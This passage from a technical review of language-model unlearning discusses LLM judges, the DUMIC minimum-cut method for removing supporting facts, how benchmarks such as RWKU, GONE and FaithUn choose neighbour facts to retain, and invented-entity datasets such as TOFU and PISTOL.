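The agreement is good evidence that the judge can follow the instructions. The explanations are weaker evidence that its own knowledge has no influence, because a model's written reasoning may omit something that affected its score. Research on a related task gives reason for concern that this knowledge does have an influence. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) deliberately replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to mark answers against them. A judge that followed its instructions would accept any answer that matched the reference. On a set of science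 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the true references to 49.8% with random false ones. It often rejected answers that matched the reference it was given.

The problem disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, so the cause was the conflict between the two. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve it, so an instruction to use no external knowledge offers weaker protection.

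Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5's accuracy on the science questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3% in its ordinary version, but only from 99.0% to 85.2% in the version that reasons before answering. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when judging, but it suggests that stronger models may make the problem worse. Its evidence about stronger models comes from a different task, though, while Lee and colleagues measured judging directly. o4-mini is a reasoning model, so it may be closer to GPT-5 than to GPT-4o, but neither paper reports results for it.

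A more direct check would replace every name in the graph and in the target with an invented one. The evidence would keep the same structure, but the judge could not recognise the conclusion. If the ratings stayed the same, the judge's own knowledge would not be affecting them.

### What an outsider could recover

The judge does all the reasoning, so the score measures what an outsider could infer from the model's answers, as it does with deduction by fixed rules.

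But this outsider has an unusual advantage, because the test starts from the answer. It keeps only paths that end at the right object, and the judge sees the target before weighing the evidence. Somebody trying to find out which buildings B+H designed could not pick them out this way, because the same two-step path would lead from the architects to every other building the property company owns, and the evidence for those buildings would look just as good.

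The rating therefore measures how well the evidence supports a suggested answer, not whether it singles that answer out. A tester could check this by rating rival answers in the same way. If ten other buildings also got a 4, the evidence would do little to identify the right one.

The beliefs that support an inference can themselves be false. One of the 50 targets in the comparison with human raters was that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The human rating for the evidence was 4, while the judge's was 1. The human rating was based partly on a chain in which Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, and Pineville is in Iredell County. None of these three statements is true, and the second puts a county inside one of its own towns. The raters were right to accept the chain, because their instructions told them to treat every triple as fact.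 However, a model this confused about local geography would also support many wrong answers, and an outsider could not tell which one to believe.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extracted knowledge is inaccurate, but they treat it as true because they want to know what the model's own beliefs imply. This is reasonable for removing those beliefs from the model, but less so for estimating what somebody could learn from it.

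Confirming a suspicion can itself do harm. Someone who already suspects that two people are married, or that a patient has a certain illness, only needs the model's other answers to support the suspicion. A test that starts from the answer is realistic in such cases.

The test can also miss evidence, because YAGO3-10 leaves out clues such as attending board meetings. Wei and colleagues add that a real adversary might reason better than either the judge or the students. Knowing the answer in advance inflates the estimate of how much an outsider could recover, while gaps in the graph lower it.

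### Choosing which facts to remove

A graph of supporting paths can also help improve unlearning, because it shows which other facts a developer would have to remove. Wang, Wei and colleagues used this idea to build a three-stage method called deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts (DUMIC).

DUMIC starts its search at the target's subject, prompting the model for related facts and noting the entities in its reply. It also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the model's internal representations into words, to find entities that are active inside the model but absent from the reply. For each entity, DUMIC asks the model whether a relation connects that entity to the current one, and then continues from there. At the last permitted step, it checks only for a link to the target's object, which greatly reduces the number of questions.

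**Pruning.** A path between two entities may not support the target, so a language model reads each path and decides whether its facts alone imply the target. The facts must then pass the known-fact filter.

To block every remaining path to the target, DUMIC picks a set of facts in which the model has the lowest total confidence, and the developer unlearns those facts together with the target. The method therefore tends to remove facts that the model is less confident in.

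Adding the internal search to the replies raised the number of valid paths by 66% for Gemma 4 31B, to 1,376, and by 18% for Qwen3.5-27B, to 2,618. These paths covered 93% of the targets for Gemma and 96% for Qwen. Gemma's total is still only about half the number of paths in the graph made from the Harry Potter novels. Pruning removed 48% of the candidate paths for Gemma and 22% for Qwen. The search took an average of 158 seconds per target on Gemma and 80 seconds on Qwen.

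### A small cut

Suppose the target is that Ginny Weasley is Ron's sister, and that the search finds six supporting facts. The confidence values here are invented.

| Fact | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ron's father is Arthur | 0.95 |
| Ron's mother is Molly | 0.97 |
| Ron's brother is Fred | 0.85 |
| Fred's father is Arthur | 0.80 |
| Arthur's daughter is Ginny | 0.90 |
| Molly's daughter is Ginny | 0.92 |

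Three paths lead from Ron to Ginny: through Arthur, through Molly, and through Fred and then Arthur. The minimum cut removes Arthur–Ginny, which is on two of the paths, and Molly–Ginny, for a total weight of 0.90 + 0.92 = 1.82. Removing the lowest-weight fact on each path separately would also remove Fred–Arthur, raising the total to 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.80 = 2.62. Removing all the links next to Ron would give a total of 0.95 + 0.97 + 0.85 = 2.77.

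The model keeps every fact about Ron and his brother but loses the facts about who Ginny's parents are. The method doesn't account for which facts people care about, but a developer who knows this could weight the facts differently.

Computers can find a minimum cut quickly even in a large graph, whereas finding the smallest set of facts to forget under Wu and colleagues' rules can be intractable. The minimum cut is faster to find because it simplifies the problem by blocking every route through the combined graph, including routes that join the start of one valid path to the end of another. Those routes may not support the target at all, so the cut can remove more facts than necessary.

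Unlearning can also remove too little. "Arthur's daughter is Ginny" and "Ginny's father is Arthur" state the same fact in opposite directions, and unlearning one direction may leave the other intact. If the model still names Arthur when asked for Ginny's father, anyone can infer the fact it was supposed to forget.

### What the cuts achieved

Wang and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to each of three lists of facts: the 100 targets alone, the targets plus the cuts, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search found.

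Their effectiveness score has the same name as the one in Wei's earlier work but measures something else. A supporting path scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong after unlearning. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the weakest fact on the path. If that confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the path scores (0.9 − 0.45) / 0.9 = 0.5. The score uses neither the target itself nor a judge's rating of the evidence after unlearning.

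The paths for this score come from the graph of the novels, not from the search DUMIC uses to choose what to unlearn, so the score also covers paths that the search missed.

The table shows the results for NPO with added training on retained data. "Nearby" is the share of nearby answers that stayed the same.

| Facts unlearned | Qwen: number | Qwen: effectiveness | Qwen: nearby | Gemma: number | Gemma: effectiveness | Gemma: nearby |
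|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and cuts | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

On Qwen, the cuts achieved most of the gain from removing every supporting fact and did much less damage. On Gemma, removing every supporting fact severely damaged the model's knowledge of nearby facts, and with gradient ascent it also reduced the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks to zero. The cuts avoided this collapse but left many paths intact. Across the five methods, effectiveness with the cuts ranged from 0.883 to 0.936 on Qwen and from 0.491 to 0.700 on Gemma.

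The last column for each model somewhat understates the damage, because the measure of nearby answers excludes the supporting facts. In the Weasley example, forgetting Ginny's parents would not count as damage. The cuts can also lower scores on the reasoning tasks. For gradient ascent with retained data, Gemma scored 0.814 on these tasks before unlearning, 0.744 after unlearning only the targets, and 0.590 with the cuts.

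Some of the improvement comes from unlearning more facts. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by expanding the list of targets to 236 facts, the same number as were unlearned with the cuts. For the NPO variant in the table, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716 with the longer list and to 0.883 with the cuts. About half of the gain therefore required choosing the right facts. Across the five methods, the longer list alone accounted for a third to three-quarters of the gain. With every method, it also damaged nearby facts less than the cuts did.

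The 100 targets were the ones with the most supporting paths in the novels' graph. Average effectiveness on Qwen was 0.991 when Wang and colleagues used the top 50, 0.915 with the top 100, and 0.729 with the top 200. They suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the paths to the additional targets. A cut can block only the paths the search has found, so a fact with a few obscure supporting paths may be harder to protect than one with many obvious ones.

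## Neighbour facts that should survive

A developer who removes supporting facts to protect a target also has to decide which facts near the target in the graph the model should keep. Testers check whether the model still knows these neighbour facts. If a model has to forget Stephen King, for example, it should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*.

Questions on unrelated subjects can reveal a complete collapse, but unlearning often damages facts close to the target and leaves most others intact. It is hard to decide how close to the target a fact can be before the model should lose it too, and testers disagree widely.

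### How the tests choose neighbours

*RWKU* has questions about 200 celebrities and another 11,379 about their neighbours, or about 57 per celebrity. It draws the neighbours from the entities linked from each person's Wikipedia page, filtered by popularity and with the help of GPT-4. A neighbour fact has to be closely related to the person without falling entirely within the subject to be forgotten. Applying this rule takes judgement, because a hyperlink shows that two pages are related but not how.

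Shah and colleagues count links in the graph they build from the model's answers. The protagonist of *The Shining* is one link away when the target is Stephen King, and that character's occupation is two links away. A third set of questions applies common relations, such as "spouse", to other entities.

Wei and colleagues ask the model to forget single facts rather than everything about a person. The neighbours of a target fact are triples within three links of its subject or object, except those on a supporting path. A neighbour counts as preserved if the model gives the same answer (Yes, No or Unknown) as it did before unlearning, even if that answer was wrong.

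*GONE* chooses neighbour facts that have the same subject as the target fact but a different relation. A model that has to forget Einstein's Nobel Prize should still answer correctly when asked where he was born. The two objects, here the prize and the birthplace, must be more than three links apart, and the relations must belong to different families. The search for links must ignore the route through Einstein himself, because that route connects the objects of any two facts about him.

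FaithUn, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, does not use distance. It has 8,377 questions for testing forgetting, based on 200 famous people and 19 relations from Wikidata. It also has questions that share the target's answer for a different reason, which the model should still get right. If the target is Tom Cruise's country, the model should still be able to say which country another American comes from. These questions reveal when a method has only taught the model to avoid saying "the United States".

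Yang and colleagues call unlearning "superficial" when a model keeps a connected fact it should have forgotten or loses an unconnected one. They found that existing methods fail by this standard. Their own method, KLUE, did better by changing only the neurons that contribute most to the target answer.

### One fact, two verdicts

Five facts about King and his family show how much these definitions differ. For *RWKU* and Shah and colleagues, the request is to forget King, while for the others it is to forget only who his wife is. "Untested" means the test would not use the fact as a neighbour.

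| Fact | *RWKU* | Shah and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | *GONE* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's wife is Tabitha King | Should go | Should go | Should go | Should go | Should go |
| King's son is Joe Hill | Should go | Should go | This or the next should go | Untested | Should stay |
| Joe Hill's mother is Tabitha King | Should stay | Should stay | This or the previous should go | Untested | Should stay |
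| King was born in Portland | Should go | Should go | Should stay | Should stay | Should stay |
| The protagonist of *The Shining* is Jack Torrance | Should stay | Should stay | Should stay | Untested | Should stay |

Whether a model should still be able to give King's birthplace depends on what it was supposed to forget. If it was supposed to forget King entirely, the answer "Portland" is a leak. If it was supposed to forget only his marriage, failing to answer "Portland" shows that unlearning damaged a fact it should have kept.

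The fact about Joe Hill's mother is harder to classify, because the tests treat it differently even when the request is the same. Together with the fact that Hill is King's son, it strongly suggests that Tabitha is King's wife, so Wei and colleagues' test counts the two facts together as a leak. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, losing the fact counts as damage, because the question about Hill's mother has the same answer as the target but does not use the target triple. A method that stopped the model from ever naming Tabitha King would therefore do well on Wei and colleagues' test and badly on Yang and colleagues'.

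*GONE* avoids the dispute by choosing retained facts that are clearly separate from the target, so it cannot detect damage to the facts in between. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) criticise Shah and colleagues for relying on a graph built by the model, because facts that should be forgotten can end up among those the model is meant to keep, and vice versa.

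### How damage falls with distance

Shah and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured accuracy on their three retained sets for each method. The table shows the averages and the results for five of the methods.

| Method | One link away | Two links away | General relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.9 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Average of twelve methods | 61.7 | 67.7 | 76.5 |
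| Instruction in the prompt | 34.2 | 52.5 | 93.4 |
| Unlearning via logit difference (ULD) | 74.2 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Task vectors | 77.2 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 73.8 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

On average, the model lost 38% of its original accuracy on facts one link away, 31% on facts two links away and 23% on general relations. The averages for Phi-4-mini, Granite and the invented authors in TOFU follow the same order. But as with the multi-hop results, the figures for real people come from at most six celebrities.

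The prompt instruction has the steepest gradient. It tells the model that it no longer knows about King, and the model probably applies this to anything it associates with him, including *The Shining*. The model can still answer questions about spouses in general, so its score on general relations barely falls.

ULD has the best balance between forgetting and keeping. Shah and colleagues combine the two in one score:

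overall score = 2 × *F* × *R* / (*F* + *R*)

Here *F* is 100 minus the average accuracy on one-, two- and three-hop questions about the target, and *R* is the average of the three retained scores. ULD has an *F* of 80.7 and an *R* of 79.7, for an overall score of 80.2. With task vectors, the model retains slightly more (*R* is 82.3) but forgets much less (*F* is 57.7), so the overall score is lower, at 67.8.

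Averaging the retained scores can hide damage close to the target. The prompt instruction has an average (*R*) of 60.0, higher than gradient ascent, DPO or NPO without training on retained data (53.1 to 55.8). But it has the lowest score of the twelve methods on facts one link from the target, and only its 93.4 on general relations raises the average.

The effect of distance also depends on what the developer trains the model to keep. Without training on retained data, gradient ascent, DPO and NPO scored 9 to 15 points lower on facts one link from the target than on facts two links away. In the variants that add training on retained data or a penalty for changing answers on it, the gap was at most 6 points, and with gradient ascent it reversed. The gap probably shrank because Shah and colleagues took their retained text from the Wikipedia pages linked from each celebrity's page, so these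 variants trained the model on the target's closest neighbours. A developer who used random text instead might see a larger gap.

### What distant questions miss

Many unlearning experiments check for damage with a general exam. *RWKU* reports such exams alongside its neighbour questions. Its experiments unlearned one person at a time from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the results are averaged over 100 people. The exams in the table are MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, in which the model writes its own answers. Every method except the prompt instruction changed all the model's weights.

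| Method | Target | Neighbours | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 53.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 48.2 |
| DPO, with invented facts as the preferred answers | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 25.8 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| Training to say "I do not know the answer" | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 59.3 |

The instruction in the prompt cut the neighbour score by 39% but the MMLU score by only 3%. A tester who relied on MMLU would have concluded that the method was almost harmless. The damage from DPO, which had rewarded the model for making things up, showed in the TriviaQA score. But after refusal training, the TriviaQA score rose even though the neighbour score fell by a quarter.

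The neighbour score also depends on the form of the questions. After refusal training, it dropped from 85.3 to 45.6 on ordinary questions but only from 95.6 to 86.9 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model had therefore kept most of these facts and was probably refusing to answer questions about them. A user is little better off than if the model had forgotten the facts, but a developer could fix the refusals by adding neighbour questions with their correct answers to the training data.

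The choice of neighbours can greatly change how much damage a test finds. NEDS, the method from *GONE* that protects facts near the target, lowered Llama's score on *GONE*'s retained facts from 0.728 to 0.698, a loss of 4%. On *RWKU*'s neighbours, it lowered the score from 90.7 to 57.7, a loss of 36%. *GONE* attributes the larger loss to neighbours that are too entangled with the target and to *RWKU*'s lack of a clear boundary.

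Differences in training may matter just as much. The retained data for the *RWKU* run came from that benchmark's general exams, not from facts near each celebrity. The model's TriviaQA score rose to 55.3, as expected after training on similar questions, but its knowledge of the neighbours collapsed. A retained set can therefore look safe simply because the developer trained on similar material.

### Similar questions can be far apart in the graph

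Peleg and colleagues sort retained questions into 16 tiers by how close they are in meaning to the target. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, one of their targets, the closest tier covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. More distant tiers cover the Columbia disaster, then other accidents and space missions.

They tested several methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including an earlier one that trains the model to answer "No idea". When the training data did not cover the closest tier, this method produced the following scores.

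| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closest tier | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiers 1 to 5 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Tiers 6 to 15 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 88.0 |

The model lost all its correct answers in the closest tier and almost none elsewhere. Every reported score for that tier on this topic is a multiple of 4, which suggests the tier has only 25 questions, so the model may have lost just 11 correct answers. But every other method tested on the same training data also lowered the tier's score by at least 28 points.

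Their test also includes questions that are far from the target in any knowledge graph but use similar wording. "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" has the same form as a question about how soon the shuttle broke apart. Gradient ascent with training on retained data reduced accuracy on questions like this from 36% to 6%. Accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on questions that share a word with the target, such as one about the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep. Representation misdirection (RMU) reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the same word in lower case.

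Links in a graph therefore predict only some of the damage to neighbouring facts. Yang and colleagues use same-answer questions to test for a similar effect, in which a method suppresses a name wherever it appears. A thorough test would choose neighbours by form, vocabulary and answer as well as by distance in the graph.

*GONE* also compared retained facts by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representations of the target facts. After unlearning, the average probability of the right answer was 0.85 for the least similar quarter and 0.75 for the most similar. This fits the idea that unlearning also affects facts the model represents similarly. However, *GONE* does not report separate figures for these quarters before unlearning, so some of the gap may have existed already.

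### Keeping neighbours also keeps clues

Facts near the target are the most likely to help someone infer it. If a model still knows that Joe Hill's father is Stephen King and his mother is Tabitha King, anyone can infer that Tabitha is probably King's wife. Under Wu and colleagues' strict family rules, the two parent facts imply the marriage, so a model can't keep both and still count as having forgotten it.

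Wei and colleagues report the conflict in their results. When unlearning left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged, the supporting facts also stayed largely intact, so the target could still be inferred. In nearly every such setting with Qwen, the model kept at least 63% of its original supporting triples, compared with at most 41% in the settings with more damage.

Their Llama results do not fit. In ten settings that left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged, the model lost more than half of its supporting triples. This may be because the two measures use different standards. A supporting triple drops out of the graph once the model is too unsure of it, even if the model still answers Yes, while a neighbour counts as damaged only if the answer changes.

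The inference could still be possible after most of the supporting triples were lost. Gradient ascent on sentences, applied to all of Llama's weights, left only 26% of the original supporting triples but barely lowered the judge's ratings. Keeping the neighbours does not guarantee that the supporting triples survive, but a small share of those triples can be enough for the inference.

Forgetting a target fact may conflict only mildly with keeping neighbours that do not support it. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, adding training on retained data to gradient ascent, DPO and NPO raised the average retained score by 15 to 20 points, but raised accuracy on questions about the target by only 1 to 2 points. Knowing that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* does not reveal who wrote the book, so a model can keep the first fact and lose the second. Their test does not check what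 an outsider could infer by combining the retained answers, so it may understate how much those answers reveal about the target.

Better training data also helps. Peleg and colleagues included some questions from the closest tier in training and held back others for the test. They then unlearned four topics one after another with JensUn++, an improved method. Accuracy on the closest tier fell only from 44.0% to 38.7%, and the model revealed 3% of the target facts in response to at least one direct, reverse or indirect question. Much of the damage to neighbouring facts in earlier experiments was therefore avoidable. But the indirect questions use contextual clues to ask for the target fact itself, so a model could pass them and still supply separate facts from which a person could infer the target.

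### Where the line should fall

Yang and colleagues require a model to forget only the target triple. This rule is easy to apply and does the least damage, but a model can pass even if it still names Joe Hill's parents.

*DUSK* (*Do Not Unlearn Shared Knowledge*, 2025) takes a similar position on documents. If a fact appears both in a document to be forgotten and in one to be kept, the model should keep the fact. The benchmark therefore gives a separate score for questions that rely only on the documents to be forgotten. It also stops each method after the first pass through the training data that brings its score on facts unique to the retained documents below 70, so that methods face a similar limit on damage. Even with this much damage allowed, models often still answered questions about the facts they were meant to forget.

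The strict standard for unlearning supports this position, because a model retrained without the unwanted documents would still learn any fact that appears elsewhere. Likewise, a model retrained without any direct statement of King's marriage could still learn who Joe Hill's parents are and infer the marriage from that. Deep unlearning therefore requires more than retraining without the target statement would achieve.

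Wang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all accept that stronger goal. *UIPE* (2025) has a similar aim and removes knowledge that is highly correlated with the target, on the grounds that a model could otherwise reconstruct the target by reasoning. In its experiments, this made gradient ascent and its variants more effective on TOFU and on WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge. But a fact can be closely associated with the target without revealing it, and removing all such facts would take away many of the neighbours that other tests protect.

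Removing some facts puts more neighbouring knowledge at risk than removing others. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) predicts, before unlearning, how a model will answer questions about a fact afterward, based on how connected the fact is to the model's other knowledge. At best, its predictions ranked two cases with opposite outcomes correctly about 83% of the time. A developer could use such predictions to find the targets that need more than direct removal, and avoid losing neighbours unnecessarily when removing the rest.

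The purpose of the request also matters. Someone who wants a document's influence removed has little reason to object if the model learned the same facts from another source. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, an address that anyone can work out from three other answers is no safer than one the model states directly. That person has good reason to accept more damage to nearby facts, though the lost facts may be about other people who never asked to be forgotten.

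Peleg and colleagues argue that the retained set in effect defines what the model has to forget, so unlearning is ill-defined until someone sets a detailed boundary. Setting one means listing, for each request, the nearby facts that the model should keep. Making the list doesn't settle whether Joe Hill's mother belongs on it, but a tester can report the supporting facts separately from the other neighbours. Readers can then count the loss of supporting facts as a success if they want secrecy or as damage if they want precision.

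## Invented people and real ones

Nobody has a full list of what a model has read about Stephen King's family, so a tester cannot be sure which facts about them the model learned, or how else it might arrive at a fact it was supposed to forget. With an invented family, the tester writes every fact and decides how the facts connect, then teaches them to the model by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. The tester can also train a reference model on all the facts except those to be forgotten, to see how a model answers when it never learned them. But facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts the model picked up from ordinary text.

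### TOFU and its reference model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fictitious world that much later work uses. It contains 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, written by GPT-4. In a trial run, GPT-4 chose the details itself, and most of its authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes", "shadows" or "whispers" in the title. A model could guess such details without having learned them, so for the final version Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

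The model learns about all 200 authors and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference model learns only about the others. To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question about the forgotten authors:

truth ratio = average probability of five false answers / probability of a reworded right answer

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. The ratio is low when the model favours the truth. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then looks for the largest gap between the two models' distributions of truth ratios and gives a *p*-value. A high *p*-value means that the test cannot tell the unlearned model from the reference. (Maini and colleagues call this value "forget quality", but it has nothing to do with the relative score of that name in earlier sections.)

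None of their four unlearning methods achieved a *p*-value above the usual threshold of 0.05 when the model had to forget two authors. With longer lists, some models reached high *p*-values but were no longer usable. A model that produces gibberish gives similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, so its truth ratios can match those of a model that was never trained on the authors.

The *p*-value also depends on the number of questions. Under Maini and colleagues' formula, a difference is significant at the 0.05 level with 40 questions about two authors only if the largest gap exceeds 0.30. With 400 questions about 20 authors, a gap of 0.10 is enough. Imperfect unlearning that would fail the longer test could therefore pass the shorter one.

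Even without the statistics, an untaught model is useful because it shows what a model scores without knowing the facts. Llama-2-7B had an average ROUGE of 0.364 on these questions before any training on the authors and 0.985 afterward. If unlearning brought it down to 0.40, it would have lost 59% of its total score, but 94% of what it had gained from training, or (0.985 − 0.40) / (0.985 − 0.364). The real reference model would probably score somewhat above 0.364, since it has learned the style of the answers.

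Later work has kept the same reference. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) handles a series of deletion requests and makes the comparison on all authors forgotten so far, so the score falls if information deleted earlier resurfaces. *FAME* (2025) provides data on 1,000 invented actors in five languages.

### Linking the invented entities

The invented authors in TOFU are almost entirely unconnected, so its questions are of little use for testing connected facts. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, first tried giving some of these authors invented friends, teachers and co-authors, which made little difference to the results. They then built PISTOL, a system for generating contracts between invented companies and people. The tester first draws a graph, with companies as points and contracts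 as links, and can make it as dense as needed. Names are made of random letters, as in Empblq LLC, so they give no clues. Each contract has 20 details, such as the signing date, with one question about each.

One of their datasets has three separate groups of ten companies. The companies form a simple chain of 9 contracts in the sparse group, while in the dense group every company has a contract with every other, which makes 45. Qiu and colleagues had models forget one contract at a time and combined forgetting and keeping in one score:

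deviation = 100 × √(*F*² + (1 − *R*)²)

Here *F* is the ROUGE score on the forgotten contract and *R* is the score on the rest, so 0 is perfect and higher is worse. The table shows the results for two methods.

| Method and model | 9 contracts | 21 contracts | 45 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama 2 7B | 43.0 | 46.9 | 57.6 |
| Gradient ascent, Mistral 7B | 27.5 | 38.1 | 40.5 |
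| Gradient ascent, Gemma 7B | 30.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 22.1 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| DPO, Mistral 7B | 3.8 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| DPO, Gemma 7B | 17.1 | 15.7 | 16.9 |

Density makes gradient ascent clearly less effective but hardly affects DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know". Another dataset compares two contracts of the same company, one with a partner that has seven contracts in all and one with a partner that has no others. The contract with the busier partner was harder to forget in 14 of 15 combinations of method and model. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) repeated this comparison and got the same result.

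A likely cause of the extra difficulty is that a company with many contracts appears in many similar training questions, which makes it harder for the model to separate the contract it must forget from the others. Inference is unlikely to explain it, because PISTOL generates the terms of each contract at random, so nobody can deduce one contract's signing date from another's. Other contracts may repeat a company's address, but that affects at most two of the 20 questions. PISTOL therefore measures how connections affect the removal of a fact, whereas EDU-RELAT, the invented family tree, measures whether connections let someone deduce it.

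Qiu and colleagues also put two famous names, Goldman Sachs and William Shakespeare, into the dense group as a stand-in for knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text. Forgetting was harder for Goldman Sachs, the more widely mentioned of the two, in 12 of 15 pairings. Because the contracts were still invented, the experiment suggests that a famous name can make a new fact harder to remove, but does not show whether old facts about Goldman Sachs are harder to remove too.

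### Whether models join the facts they learn

A fictitious world can also show how a model stores facts that follow from one another. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) went further than TOFU by training small models from scratch only on artificial triples. The subjects, relations and objects are code numbers, and a few filler words turn each triple into a sentence. Their model has only 31 million parameters, less than 1/200 the size of Llama 3 8B, so it is practical to train many times.

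In the basic version, each subject has six relations, and each relation has 400 possible objects. Iofinova and Alistarh looked for the number of subjects that the model could learn with high but imperfect accuracy, which roughly measures its capacity. The model learned 120,000 subjects with 95% accuracy.

They then added nested relations, in which one fact follows from two others:

- Mary works at Acme.
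- Acme is in Springfield.
- Mary lives in Springfield.

The training data contained all three kinds of sentence. A model that worked out people's homes from their employers would need very little extra capacity, because it would only have to learn one location per employer. Iofinova and Alistarh estimate this at about 41,000 bits, compared with millions for the basic facts. The model should therefore still have managed close to 120,000 subjects, but it managed about 80,000, a third fewer.

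A rough calculation shows that this is close to storing every fact separately. Picking one of 400 objects takes 8.6 bits, so six basic facts take about 52 bits per subject. The nested relations have 40 possible answers each, or 5.3 bits, so storing six of those as well takes about 84 bits in total. A model with room for the basic facts of 120,000 subjects could then hold 120,000 × 52 / 84, or about 74,000 subjects. The actual figure of 80,000 is much nearer to 74,000 than to 120,000. Training for five times as long did not help the model find the pattern, as its accuracy on the larger set stayed below 90%.

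Changing the facts gave the same result. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed one fact about a subject, the model learned the change but almost never updated the fact that followed from it. Overwriting a whole relation also had no effect on the relation that followed from it.

If a model stores Mary's home separately, it can answer "Springfield" to an indirect question even after it has completely lost the fact about her employer. A tester who treats her home as a consequence of her employer would wrongly take that answer as a sign that the employer fact survived. The same could happen in any test that teaches the model the implied facts directly, as EDU-RELAT does.

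The model did share some storage in a simpler case, where one relation always had the same value as another. Changing a single fact with the editing method ROME also changed the matching fact 90% of the time. But when the researchers retrained all the weights to overwrite one whole relation, the other barely changed.

A model this small, trained on one rigid sentence pattern, might miss regularities that a larger one would find. But neither size nor varied wording is enough on its own. The models tested in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* included GPT-4o and had seen each fact in 30 wordings, yet they could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning. They succeeded only when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

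### How fine-tuned facts differ from pretrained ones

Fine-tuning puts the invented facts at the end of a model's training, and the timing affects how well the model remembers them. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, pretrained pairs of models on the same web text, adding material such as invented biographies for one model in each pair. In some runs they added the material only during one quarter of the training. Models trained on it in the first quarter had forgotten it by the end, while those trained on it in the last quarter remembered more than models trained on it throughout.

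Real facts also usually reach a model in many wordings, while testers often teach an invented fact in a single sentence. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri measured the effect of this difference with the invented family. After learning each fact from one sentence, Llama 2 7B gave the right ending an average probability of 0.95 in that sentence but only 0.47 in a new wording. Training on three wordings raised the probability for new wordings to 0.68. A model taught a fact in one wording is therefore much less likely to answer a paraphrased question correctly, even before unlearning starts. It may also be unable to answer the question in reverse, because of the reversal curse.

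None of this proves that real facts are harder to remove. Ordinary text varies its wording, which helped selective unlearning in experiments by Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (results were as good or better in 44 of 48 comparisons). But ordinary text also mixes many facts in one passage, which hindered unlearning. The experiments did not test pretrained facts, so they cannot show which effect is larger for those facts.

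### Direct comparisons

The closest comparison so far comes from models that handle images as well as text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The models knew the real ones from pretraining and learned the invented ones by fine-tuning. The researchers applied NPO with the same settings to both kinds and measured the remaining knowledge after each pass through the data. In both models, the invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly.

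Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If a model learned something by fine-tuning, a developer can remove it without harming older knowledge by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. No such earlier version is available for pretrained knowledge, and under their assumptions forgetting it always damages some other knowledge. The minimum damage rises roughly with the square of the amount of forgetting. But restoring the old weights would also erase every invented fact the model was supposed to keep, such as those about TOFU's 180 other authors, which weakens the first half of the argument.

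Using the same settings for both kinds of knowledge is also a limitation. The same paper compares two unlearning methods at two learning rates, and which one does better depends on the rate. A setting that suits fine-tuned facts could make pretrained facts look harder to remove than they are.

In a text-only test, *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to real facts from a question set that comes with TOFU and to PISTOL's contracts. The table shows ROUGE scores for Llama 2 7B, which should be low for forgotten facts and high for kept ones. AlphaEdit and WISE are knowledge-editing methods, used here to replace the answer with a refusal.

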